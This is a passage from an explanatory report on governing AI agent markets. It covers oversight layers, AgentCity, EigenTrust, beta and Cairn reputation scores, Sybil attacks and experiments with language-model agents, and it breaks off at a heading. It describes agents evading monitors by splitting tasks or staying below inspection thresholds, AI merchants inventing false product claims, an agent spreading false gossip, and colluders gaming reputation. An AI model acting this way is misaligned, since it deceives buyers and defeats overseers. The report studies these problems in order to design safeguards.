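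If the seller's agent, the AI judge and the monitoring software all run on the same model and one accepts a false table, the others may accept it too. Using different models would help only partly, since they often make the same mistakes. In their later paper, Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "cognitive monoculture" built on a few models and a few safety-training methods.

The layers also share infrastructure. Identity, reputation, stakes and access controls all rely on the central directory, so an attacker who corrupted it would weaken them all at once. Courts and human inspectors are less likely to fail for the same reason as the software, but they act far more slowly. Four layers are still better than one, but how much better depends on how differently they work, which nobody has measured for the proposed market.

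### Is a market easier to govern than one mind?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers could regulate visible transactions between agents instead of trying to align a hidden thought process. This is plausible, since a market operator can tax, slow down or reverse a transaction without understanding why the agent made it. In a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton (2025) makes a related case for payment systems. They offer chokepoints where the authorities can intervene at scale and later reverse the intervention, which is useful when nobody is sure that an agent has done wrong.

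But overseers may see a transaction without understanding it. The German petrol stations posted their prices publicly, and it still took researchers to show that margins had risen. A malicious customer can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks for different agents, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Agents can learn to stay just below the threshold that triggers an inspection. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes keeping some thresholds secret for this reason, but secrecy makes it harder for honest owners to tell whether the overseers are treating them fairly.

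A market also does not remove the need to align individual agents. Each agent is still an opaque model, and the plan includes baseline safety as one of its layers. The comparison with a single AGI is therefore most convincing for harms that have to pass through a payment or another controlled channel, and much weaker when agents communicate outside those channels or carry out a harmful plan through steps that each look normal.

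### Who would run the market

The DeepMind plan gives great power to whoever keeps the directory, certifies agents and can pause trading. Tomašev and colleagues say the main danger is capture, in which powerful people, or even a patchwork AGI, could take over these controls and disable them or turn them against others. They want several independent overseers and measures against monopoly, but they do not settle who would appoint the overseers.

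Platforms already claim some of this power. JOLT Digest, a publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, discusses a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Amazon says Perplexity may not go where Amazon has expressly forbidden it to go, even through software. Perplexity says an agent authorised by a user could count as an extension of that user. Amazon's position would let platforms decide which agents may act, while Perplexity's would give more of that power to principals. JOLT Digest favours treating these as two questions, with the user's delegation determining whom an agent acts for and the platform's permission determining where it may act.

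*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) goes further toward the user's side by proposing an agent economy without platforms, in which agents serve their users and communicate through open protocols that no company can close off to others. Each agent would carry credentials that state what it can do and link it, probably under a pseudonym, to a person or company that others could hold to account. This would shift power from platforms to users, but also to whoever issues the credentials.

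### AgentCity: agents legislate and people judge

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a system, designed to run on a public blockchain, that would divide power among agents, software and people. Agents would write the rules for each project, software would enforce them, and people would judge misconduct. This division is meant to prevent what Ruan and Zhang call the "Logic Monopoly", in which a group of agents plans its work, carries it out and judges the result without any person being able to see the process.

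At least five agents would have to sponsor a proposal for dividing up a project. After a structured debate, agents would vote by ranking the options. Each agent would have one vote, and turnout would have to reach 60%. Software would check the winning option against a constitution that only people can change, then turn it into a smart contract. Agents could decide budgets, deadlines and quality standards this way, but they could not change how the system rates them.

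Agents would then bid for the work. By default, quality makes up 60% of a bid's score and price 40%, with quality calculated as the agent's reputation multiplied by how well its skills fit the task. On a $100 job, an established agent with a reputation of 0.9 and perfectly matching skills scores 0.62 if it asks for $80. A newcomer with the same skills starts with a reputation of 0.5 and would have to ask for only $20 to tie. The formula could therefore make it very expensive to build a record, though buyers are right to value one. A separate fairness rule limits concentration, but it would still let one agent in a market of 15 take about 63% of the tasks.

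Ruan and Zhang argue that the group will serve people well if each agent answers to its owner and most owners are reasonable. The two researchers who shared a token budget are a counterexample, because their faithful agents left both of them worse off than necessary. The legislature, the most attractive part of the design, would help them, because agents could vote for a limit that benefits everyone and have software enforce it. But a rule that suits every voting agent can still hurt customers, who have no vote.

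Much of the power would remain with people. Those who found and fund the economy would write its constitution, and a panel of at least five human adjudicators could amend it, freeze agents and punish owners. The system would also supply "clerk" agents to register members, run debates, present evidence and translate decisions into contracts. Ruan and Zhang assume these clerks are trustworthy. An owner with many agents would have many votes. The software would look for agents that vote alike, but it might miss groups that are small or that coordinate only on important votes.

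The planned test would run 200 agents through 200 rounds under four arrangements, from no governance to the full system, with ten runs of each. Halfway through, the researchers would add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 with high reputations and declare a finished piece of work defective. They stated in advance which results would count against their design. But when they published it in April 2026, they had completed only pilots with five agents and mock contracts. In the full test, a program with fixed rules would stand in for the human panel, so a success would not show whether people could do the judging. The finances also need work, because under the default settings the treasury would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700.

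### A constitution with its own currency

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) applies the same separation of powers to a whole economy of agent businesses. More than 60 specialised institutions made up of agents would handle tasks such as enforcing norms and updating rules. Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes collective decisions through software on a shared ledger. A second DAO would govern the global market, and a token called $NETX would be used for stakes, penalties and taxes on monopoly.

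Ruan claims that this design reverses the competitive disadvantage of safe agents, because the infrastructure runs the checks for everyone. That would work among members, but a buyer could still hire a cheaper agent outside the system, which is the same problem DeepMind's gated market faces.

The distribution of power is also less clear than the three branches suggest. If voting power in the DAO depended on token holdings, as it does in many such organisations, wealthy holders would dominate it. Ruan concedes that the theory does not yet explain when members should accept a DAO's decisions as legitimate. Ruan also works for the NetX Foundation and so has an interest in the network's adoption. The paper's main demonstration is a hypothetical walkthrough of an international financial settlement, not a deployment.

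### Tokens that cannot change hands

Agentbound tokens, proposed in 2025, address the narrower problem that an agent's reputation is less informative if its owner can sell it. Suppose the owner of an excellent translation agent sells its record. The buyer could attach the record to a worse agent and use it to win large contracts. An agentbound token would give each agent a permanent identity that nobody could transfer to another agent, much as "soulbound" tokens do for people. The proposal is a concept for further research, and it could fit into either the DeepMind plan or AgentCity.

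Even if the token were non-transferable, an owner could still sell the entire agent along with its keys, or replace the underlying model. The proposal describes the identity as self-sovereign, meaning that no central authority controls it. But a useful record must include failures, and others besides the agent must be able to report them, so much of the power would lie with whoever is allowed to add a bad mark or revoke a credential.

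Some agent projects already have tradable tokens, and they show how concentrated power can become. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) examined 13 projects with listed tokens and found that one, Virtuals Protocol, accounted for about 90% of their total market value, though market value is not the same as control over the rules. Virtuals holds payments between agents in escrow, much as the DeepMind papers propose. It also routes all trading in its agents' tokens through its own currency, so anyone who wants to trade them depends on that currency, even though the system runs on a shared ledger.

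## EigenTrust and how reputation is computed without a central authority

In most plans for an agent market, whoever is allowed to add a bad mark to a record has considerable power. One way to spread that power is to let all participants rate each other and compute reputations from the ratings with a fixed formula. Computer scientists were working on such formulas in the early 2000s, long before there were AI agents to rate, because file-sharing networks needed them.

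People on peer-to-peer networks copied music and other files directly from each other's computers, known as peers. Nobody checked what a peer offered, and some peers answered almost any search with a decoy, a file that had the right name but did not work. Blocking decoys one by one was futile because a malicious peer could always make more. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed identifying the peers that supplied the decoys instead.

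### From private ratings to a common score

Each peer begins with its own experience. Peer i's local trust in peer j, written s_ij, is the number of satisfactory downloads from j minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. Simply adding up these figures across the network would be unsafe, because a malicious peer could report a figure of a million for a friend. EigenTrust therefore converts them into shares:

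c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / (sum over all j of max(s_ij, 0))

Every peer now has one unit of trust to divide. If A's figure is 9 for B and 1 for M1, A gives B a share of 0.9 and M1 a share of 0.1. Negative figures count as zero, so a peer that has cheated A ten times gets the same share as one that A has never met. Kamvar and colleagues accept this loss of information because it keeps the calculation simple.

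The opinion of a trustworthy peer should count for more, but a peer's trustworthiness depends on the opinions of others. EigenTrust gets around this circularity by repetition. It starts with provisional scores, and in each round every peer's score flows to the peers it trusts, in proportion to its shares:

t(new) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(old) + a p

Here t is the list of all scores, and C is the table of shares. The raised T swaps the table's rows and columns, so each peer adds up the trust it receives. The list p divides one unit of trust among the peers that the network's designers trust in advance, and a is the fraction of all trust that returns to those peers each round. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, works similarly. A peer's score is the fraction of time a visitor would spend there while moving from peer to peer, usually following the trust shares at random but sometimes jumping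 back to one of the peers trusted in advance. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

### Two honest peers and two colluders

Suppose A and B are honest, while M1 and M2 work together. A gives 0.9 of its trust to B and 0.1 to M1, which once sent it a good file. B gives all its trust to A, and M1 and M2 give all of theirs to each other. The designers trust A and B in advance and set a to 0.2.

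A and B start with 0.5 each. In the first round, A receives 0.8 × 0.5 from B and 0.1 as a trusted peer, for a total of 0.5. B receives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 from A and the same 0.1, for a total of 0.46. The remaining 0.04 goes to M1. Repeating the step gives the scores in the first row of the table.

| Setting | A | B | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2, A and B trusted in advance | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
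| a = 0, nobody trusted in advance | 0 | 0 | 1 between them | |
| a = 0.2, A and M1 trusted in advance | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

When a is 0, the colluders end up with all the trust. A passes a tenth of its score to M1 in each round and none of it comes back, so even a much smaller share would eventually leave the honest pair with nothing. In the third row, the designers have mistakenly trusted M1 instead of B. The colluders then hold 59% of the trust, although nobody's ratings have changed.

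So the result depends on the people who chose the trusted peers beforehand. Kamvar and colleagues call these peers essential and suggest appointing very few of them, such as the network's designers, but leave open how to choose them. Because of this dependence, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues do not consider EigenTrust fully distributed (*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, 2021). In an agent market, whoever wrote the list of trusted peers, p, would have a power much like that of the keeper of Google DeepMind's proposed directory, but their power would be harder to notice.

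EigenTrust distributes the computation of trust scores among the peers. A peer that computed its own score could lie about it, so several other peers, called score managers, compute it and settle any disagreement by majority vote. A mathematical function assigns the score managers, which prevents a peer from choosing its own. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a group controlling more than 40% of the network could still corrupt the votes.

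### How the algorithm did in simulations

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 63 honest peers, three of them trusted in advance, and added malicious peers until they made up as much as 70% of the network. When 40% of peers were malicious and vouched for each other, about 87% of downloads were fake without a reputation system and about 10% with EigenTrust. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest peers, which were set to pass on a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. In these runs, they assumed that the score managers calculated scores correctly.

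Malicious peers caused more fake downloads when they sent some good files. In a network of 53 honest and 20 malicious peers, the share of downloads that were fake peaked at 28%, when the malicious peers sent good files in half of their uploads. They were more effective when some of them acted as spies, which sent only good files and did harm only by giving all the trust they earned to partners that sent only fakes. With about 500 good uploads, this arrangement caused about 5,000 fake downloads, compared with about 2,500 for the same number of good uploads when every malicious peer sent both good and fake files.

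Peers also need a rule for using the scores, because if everyone downloads from the highest-rated peer, that peer gains more reputation and soon serves nearly everyone. Kamvar and colleagues instead had peers choose at random, with better odds for higher scores, and reserved a 10% chance for peers with a score of zero so that newcomers could build a reputation. An attacker can exploit that 10% by sending one fake file, discarding the identity and returning under another. It can also crowd out real newcomers by filling the pool of zero-score peers with its own identities. Kamvar and colleagues proposed an entry puzzle that people can solve and computers cannot, but this wouldn't work in a network of AI agents because the honest newcomers are also computers.

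Kamvar and colleagues also concede that EigenTrust does not deal with a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred uploads. A peer that cheats only on one large job would be just as hard to stop, because the algorithm counts transactions regardless of how much harm each could do.

### The beta score

EigenTrust's scores are relative. A score of 0.42 shows that A has more of the network's trust than M1, but not how often A's files are good. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, estimate that directly. If an agent has r good results and s bad ones, its score is

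(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with nine good jobs and one bad one scores 10/12, or 0.83. An agent with one good job and no bad ones scores 2/3, or 0.67, even though its success rate is 100%. The formula amounts to giving every agent one imaginary success and one imaginary failure at the start, so a newcomer scores 0.5 and a short record can't move the score far.

The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the results so far. The score is the mean of this distribution. Before any results, the formula treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Other starting assumptions are possible, and this one underrates most newcomers in a market where almost everybody is honest.

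Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor because an agent's behavior may change. If each new rating reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, an agent with nine good jobs and one bad one scores 0.77 when the bad job was its latest and 0.84 when it was its first. They also give high-value transactions more weight, which makes it harder to build a reputation on trivial sales.

Another of their additions gives more weight to feedback from well-regarded agents. This protects the score against slander from unknown agents but turns reputation into voting power. *MiniRep* (2026), a paper on debates between AI agents, gives the example of ten agents answering a maths question, seven of them honest and three malicious but highly rated. If votes are weighted in proportion to past reputation, the three can outvote the seven once each has more than 7/3 of an honest agent's weight.

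Jøsang and Ismail describe a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built by praising each other and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Adjusting the reputation formula would not have helped much, because the ratings on record were good.

### Cairn, a reputation service for agents

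*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) adapts the beta score for AI agents. Its service, Cairn, records ratings of data sources, software tools and other agents. An agent checks the record before using one of these, then submits a rating from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) with a written reason. The agent also sets the rating's weight, normally 1 for something it used and 0.5 for something it only inspected. Raters can have different owners, but Cairn is a central service that keeps one log and issues the keys needed to write to it.

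Cairn changes the beta score by halving the weight of evidence every three days and moving the published score closer to 0.5 when there is little evidence. The size of that move depends on confidence, calculated as n / (n + 3), where n is the total remaining weight of evidence. If the agent with nine good jobs and one bad one received all ten ratings today, its confidence would be 0.77 and its published score 0.76. The agent with a single good job would have a confidence of 0.25 and a score of 0.54. After nine days without new ratings, the first agent's score would fall to about 0.55 and its confidence to 0.29. Cairn would then stop recommending it, because the default minimum confidence is 0.3.

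Rapid forgetting suits an online tool that may break or improve overnight. It works less well against fraud, since a bad record fades as quickly as a good one. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, Cairn caught 95% of the agents that began honestly and then turned bad within the simulated period. But once other agents avoided a culprit, its record drifted back toward neutral, so it got more work and failed again before Cairn flagged it a second time.

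Cairn's scores were accurate when raters told the truth. For agents that made random mistakes, the final score differed from the true success rate by an average of 0.017. How well Cairn identified agents that always answered wrongly depended on how the other agents chose whom to call. Chard and colleagues measured this with F1, which is 1 when a system flags every bad agent and no others. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose at random and 0.94 when they favoured high scores without excluding anyone. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to call any agent below a minimum score and confidence, because nobody called the bad agents and so nobody rated them. A bad agent that gets no calls does little harm, but an honest newcomer starts with zero confidence, so the same rule would exclude it too.

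Dishonest ratings were a greater threat. Agents that gave every honest agent a zero did almost no damage while they were a minority, but as they approached half of the raters, Cairn began to flag nearly all the honest agents as bad. Cairn could also detect groups that praised their own members and condemned everyone else, but only while these groups were a minority. EigenTrust kept working in simulations with far more attackers because its trust scores derived from a few chosen peers. Cairn's formula has no such trusted peers, and each rater sets the weight of its own rating.

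Cairn's search function has a different weakness, which is that it often misses tools with mostly negative reviews. When an agent describes a task, the search looks for tools that others have reviewed for similar work. In tests on 218 real tools and data sources, the tool or source actually used generally appeared in the first five results 72% of the time, but only 34% of the time if its reviews were mostly negative. An agent that relies on the search may therefore never see the warnings it most needs.

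Chard and colleagues also tried Cairn's rating scale on 5,000 agents from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A language model rated three comments by each agent, and the agents' average ratings had almost no correlation with their karma, the site's measure of popularity (r = 0.02). A second model largely agreed with the first on a sample of the comments. This is a good reason not to use popularity as a stand-in for reputation, but the quality of an agent's comments is weak evidence of whether it would deliver goods or handle money honestly.

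### One attacker under many names

A safeguard that relies on an honest majority of raters works only if a majority is hard to fake. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities and passes them off as independent. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network cannot realistically prevent this without an authority that vouches for identities. People have since found Sybil ratings in ERC-8004, a public registry for agents.

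Without an authority, strangers can show that they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving many hard puzzles at once. But computers differ in power, so an attacker with as much computing power as 1,000 of the weakest legitimate participants can pass for 1,000 participants. The test must also reach everyone at the same moment. Otherwise, an attacker can use one machine to solve puzzles one after another, registering a new name each time, without limit.

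Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. If a newcomer needs five vouchers, an attacker with five accepted identities can admit any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak computer can gain extra identities if members test newcomers at different times. For example, the attacker can divide 100 honest members into 20 groups of five, show each group a different name, and finish with 20 identities that each have five honest vouchers.

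Douceur points out that many systems rely implicitly on an identity authority. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate them. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but notes that somebody must first make sure each applicant gets only one identity. This usually requires manual or in-person checks, which are slow and expensive, and the authority must also cancel lost and stolen certificates. A reputation system could still let each owner have many agents, as long as it linked them all to that owner, as the DeepMind plan would.

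### Why a neutral formula cannot be Sybil-proof

Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that a large class of formulas cannot spot fake ratings. Their theorem covers symmetric reputation functions, which compute scores only from the pattern of ratings and give no agent special treatment. If two agents swapped names and all their ratings, they would swap scores, which seems like a basic requirement of fairness. Here, a function is Sybil-proof if nobody can reach a better rank by creating extra identities. No symmetric function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score.

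The proof works by copying the whole market. Suppose there are 100 agents and the attacker's agent ranks 90th. The attacker registers 100 new identities and has them rate each other exactly as the original agents do. The ratings now form two identical networks with no links between them. A symmetric function must give the copy of the top agent the same score as the original, because swapping the networks would change nothing. The attacker therefore owns an agent that is tied for first place even though it has never done a job.

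An attacker doesn't need to copy everything. *Network Economics*, a set of course slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if the attacker may add only one identity. Both versions assume that identities and ratings are free to create. A registration fee can make the attack unprofitable, though it doesn't refute the theorem.

The copying attack fails against EigenTrust because EigenTrust is not symmetric. The copied network would contain none of the peers trusted in advance, so no trust would flow into it. A peer can still gain by adding names, though. Suppose M2 in the earlier example is a second name for M1. Without M2, and with no ratings to give, M1 would score 0.04. With M2 it scores 0.09, and the two names together have 0.17. The trusted peers do limit this gain, since all the pair's trust enters through the tenth that A gives to M1. A thousand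 more names would divide the 0.17 differently without increasing it.

### What flow-based scores gain and lose

Another asymmetric method computes a separate score for each viewer. It treats each rating as a pipe with limited capacity, and an agent's reputation is the largest flow that can reach it from the viewer. Suppose a shop trusts B with 9 units, and B trusts M with 2. M's reputation with the shop is 2, because no more can get through the second pipe. If M created 1,000 identities that each trusted it with 1,000 units, its score would still be 2, because trust from the shop could reach those identities only through M.

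The drawback is that agents no longer have one public reputation. Two shops can reach different scores for the same agent, and a shop gives an honest stranger a score of zero if no chain of ratings leads from the shop to that stranger. This would happen often on an open network, where most agents are strangers.

Stannat and colleagues identify another gap, which is that all 1,000 of M's fake identities can score 2 at once, even though none can score more. If the shop gives a small advance payment to every agent with a score of at least 2, M can collect it 1,000 times. The method therefore protects a decision about one agent much better than it protects a budget spread over many. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do, but this limit likewise offers little reassurance if an attacker can easily create many identities.

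Loiseau adds that an agent can still improve its rank under the flow method by harming a rival. Suppose the shop trusts M with 3 units and B with 2, and M trusts B with 4. B scores 5, because 2 units reach it directly and 3 through M. If M withdraws its rating, B drops to 2 and M moves ahead with its 3. (Stannat and colleagues do call the flow method rank-proof, apparently because they consider only what the fake identities can score.)

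PathRank closes this gap by using only the shortest path of trust from the viewer to each agent, with stronger trust counting as a shorter distance. A path that reaches B through M is always longer than the path to M, so no rival that ranks above M depends on M's trust for its score. Loiseau lists PathRank as secure against Sybil attacks on both scores and ranks. The method achieves this by ignoring corroboration, so if twenty independent customers all praise an agent, only the one on the shortest path counts.

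### What a good record was worth on eBay

Reputation can discourage cheating only if buyers act on it. If they do, a record can turn a single gain from cheating into losses in every later round, as with the shared token budget. Loiseau's slides show why the players must share that record when partners keep changing. If only the victim remembers, a cheat among 100 randomly paired players meets that victim again about once in 99 rounds, so cheating carries little risk.

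In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured how much real buyers cared about a seller's reputation. They worked with a vintage postcard dealer who had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative one. The dealer prepared 200 pairs of similar lots and sold one of each pair under the established name and the other under one of seven new names. A random draw decided which lot went under which name, and the dealer gave the same service under every name.

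The established seller sold 63% of the lots, compared with 56% for the newcomers. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The difference was barely statistically significant, and some of it may have come from loyal customers. People who had left the dealer feedback before accounted for 24% of bids on the established seller's lots and 11% on the newcomers'. A dishonest seller who starts again under a new name takes the same newcomer's discount on each sale.

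A second, smaller experiment compared new sellers with and without bad reviews. The researchers bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two negative ratings for each, complaining that the goods were not as described. Over 35 further pairs of lots, these ratings had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay.

The buyers were ignoring useful information. In earlier eBay data, new sellers with a clean record had a problem in 0.7% of sales, compared with 2.5% for those with exactly one bad or neutral rating. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never opened the page that showed the bad reviews. At the time, eBay listings displayed only the number of positive ratings minus negative ones, so a seller with 12 good ratings and 1 bad one looked the same as a seller with 11 good ones. In 2003, eBay also began to show the percentage of positive ratings, and another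 study they cite found that negative ratings affected prices only after that change.

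## Do language-model agents respond to reputation? Gossip games and Moltbook

A reputation system governs conduct only if agents act on it. An AI agent could read every review of a seller in seconds, whereas many eBay buyers probably never opened the page of bad reviews. But the agent might ignore the reviews, and it might do nothing to protect its own reputation. Researchers have tested language-model agents in small games and simulated shops, and have studied their behaviour on Moltbook, a social network where agents vote on each other's posts.

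### Helping strangers

The usual test is the repeated donation game. Two players meet in each round, and one of them, the donor, can give up 1 point so that the other gets 5. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used nine agents and 36 rounds, so that each pair met once. Each agent is the donor four times and the recipient four times. Each agent finishes with 16 points if everybody gives and none if nobody does. An agent that always refuses while the others keep giving finishes with 20.

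No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay a donor or retaliate against one. Any cooperation has to come from indirect reciprocity, in which I help you because others will hear about it and help me later.

Suppose every donor gives only to agents that nobody has reported for refusing. A donor with a clean record can refuse now and save 1 point, but it will never receive anything again. If it gives, it can expect to receive 5 on its next turn, pay 1 on the turn after that, and so on. Let γ be the value to the agent of a point on its next turn, compared with a point now. Giving is then worth

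−1 + 5γ − γ² + 5γ³ − … = (5γ − 1) / (1 − γ²)

This is positive whenever γ is above 1/5, the cost of giving divided by the benefit. Even a fairly impatient agent should give.

The argument fails if only the recipient learns what the donor did, since refusing then has no consequences for the donor. It also fails if the players know which round is the last. A donor in the last round has no reason to protect its reputation and will refuse. Everyone can foresee this, so a donor in the round before has no reason to protect its reputation either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agent whose owner plans to retire it after the next sale is in much the same position as a donor in the last round.

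Even under the right conditions, cooperation is not guaranteed in theory. Universal refusal is stable too, because no agent can do better by being the only one to give. Recipients in the theory also have no positive incentive to be honest, because their own payoff is the same whatever they report about the donor.

The simplest reputation score counts how often an agent has given, so refusing to help a known cheat lowers an agent's standing as much as refusing an honest stranger. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, describe more stable rules that also consider the recipient's standing, so that refusing a cheat can be justified. In their experiments, standard programs that learned by trial and error treated every recipient alike. The reward for a good deed arrives late and from a third party, which makes it hard to connect to the deed. Language models have less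 to discover, because developers can describe the whole arrangement in a prompt.

### What gossip changed

Zhu and colleagues gave their agents a public message log. After each round, the recipient chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a short message about the donor that every agent could read from then on. The researchers ran the game five times with each of eight language models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often donors gave.

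| Model | No gossip, no announced end | Gossip, no announced end | Gossip, end announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

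Gossip increased giving with every model when the prompt said that the game would continue indefinitely. All the games stopped after 36 rounds, so the last two columns differ only in what the agents believed about the ending. That difference alone took DeepSeek's reasoning mode from giving every time to never giving. The four reasoning models, in the lower half of the table, followed the theory closely, but GPT-4o Mini kept giving when it had nothing to gain.

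When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written gossip with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed which number meant good conduct. Even with that agreement, several models did worse than with full messages. Unlike a single digit, a written message can explain why a donor refused.

Written messages can also be false. In one game, a Qwen agent received a donation and then told everyone that the donor had refused. Cooperation survived such errors in most runs, partly because agents could compare the gossip with their own experience. The researchers also added two colluding agents that praised each other, accused honest agents of refusing to donate, and never donated themselves. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders.

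These results show that language models can respond to reputation, but the setting made it easy. The prompt described each agent as self-interested, rational and far-sighted, with γ set at 0.99. It also told donors that the recipient would publish a permanent message about their choice. A purchasing agent with ordinary instructions might never consider its reputation. The recipient also always knew what the donor had done, all nine agents could read the whole log, and no agent could leave and return under a new name.

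Small changes to the game also had large effects. In a version where both players decided simultaneously whether to give, with the same cost and benefit, LLaMA agents gave only 17% of the time despite the gossip. In an investment game, gossip raised the share of funds that DeepSeek's reasoning mode entrusted to partners from zero to 70%, while Kimi-K2 invested nothing with or without gossip.

### Penalising lies that nobody can check

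In the donation game, a recipient knows whether it got its 5 points, but when a shopper buys a cream described as "clinically tested", both the shopper and the marketplace may never find out whether anyone tested it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* whether penalties based on complaints alone could be useful. They built a simulated marketplace from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands and had AI merchants write the product listings. Each merchant saw some of a product's true features and could add others, true or invented.

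Even when the merchants were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false, depending on the model and the type of pressure. None of the six wordings of the instruction solved the problem across models. AI buyers offered little protection, because all four models tested as buyers usually preferred a listing with invented features to an honest one for the same product. Even the buyer model least swayed by invented features chose a listing with just one of them about 80% of the time.

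A marketplace could simply lower a merchant's score in proportion to complaints, but some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so this would punish honest merchants too. Yang and colleagues' penalty ignores complaints below a threshold:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the merchant's complaint rate, τ is the threshold, r is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied customers complained by mistake, and τ was 7.5%. A merchant with a complaint rate of 6% would receive no penalty. One with a rate of 17.5% would be 10 percentage points over the threshold.

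The term λr makes the penalty heavier for well-regarded merchants. Yang and colleagues assume that customers look less closely at a trusted merchant's claims, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. They set λ at about 3.6. The merchant with the 17.5% complaint rate would lose 0.46c with a perfect reputation and 0.28c with a reputation of 0.5.

Honest merchants kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 96% under the beta score, which has no such threshold, and 91% under a strong flat penalty. The new rule also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest merchants with all four models. Some of the protection came from shifting sales away from low-rated merchants, which works even if those merchants keep lying. But the simulation assumed that customers would avoid low-rated merchants, and the eBay experiments suggest that real buyers may not.

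With the penalty alone, merchants could see their star ratings fall but kept inventing features at almost the same rate. A short note added to a merchant's prompt after its score dropped did change their behaviour. It told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them, but didn't mention honesty. When the merchant kept this note in memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, and by 17 and 34 in the two closed ones. Without the memory, merchants started lying again once their ratings recovered.

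To check whether any extra note would have had the same effect, Yang and colleagues gave other merchants a neutral note at the same moments. It changed almost nothing, with or without the penalty. Explaining to merchants in every round that lies reduce ratings and sales also had much less effect. These merchants often mentioned the connection in their reasoning, but about half of the features they added were false.

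The combination worked, but a marketplace controls only the penalty. The note goes in the merchant's own software. An owner who wants to protect long-term sales might add it, but one who plans to make quick money and leave has no reason to.

The penalty also needs information that may be hard to get. The marketplace uses the merchants with the fewest complaints to estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints, which is harder if most merchants lie. It cannot estimate λ from complaints, so it would need to run audits or assume a value. The simulation generated mistaken complaints at random and did not test what happens when a rival deliberately files false ones. Customers also won't complain about a false claim if they never discover that it is false.

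### Moltbook, where karma buys nothing

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a version of Reddit for AI agents. Agents post in topic communities, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. An agent's karma is meant to reflect the approval its posts and comments have received. The typical agent runs on its owner's computer using OpenClaw, an open-source program, and regularly downloads Moltbook's checklist of what to do on the site.

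More than 2.6 million agents had registered on Moltbook by 12 February, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received about 97% of all upvotes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first six weeks. The top 1% of agents received 43.5% of the upvotes on posts. The median agent had 1 karma, while the leading agent had about 235,000 but had written only four posts. The paper concludes that the accounts with the most karma did not earn it by taking part.

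Votes gave little information about what agents had written. A post's length had almost no correlation with its upvotes (r = 0.06), although length is only a crude sign of quality. Comments rarely received votes at all. Of the 6.7 million comments, 97.3% received no upvotes, and there were only 1,084 downvotes in total, so a bad comment had almost no effect on its author's record.

Conversations were shallow. In 85.6% of threads that had comments, nobody replied to a comment, and 91.4% of authors never returned to a thread they had started. The median first comment arrived 55 seconds after the post. About 3% of relationships between agents were mutual, compared with 22% of follower relationships in a study of Twitter. An agent that doesn't read the replies to its own posts is unlikely to learn what others think of its conduct.

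### Did upvotes and complaints change anything?

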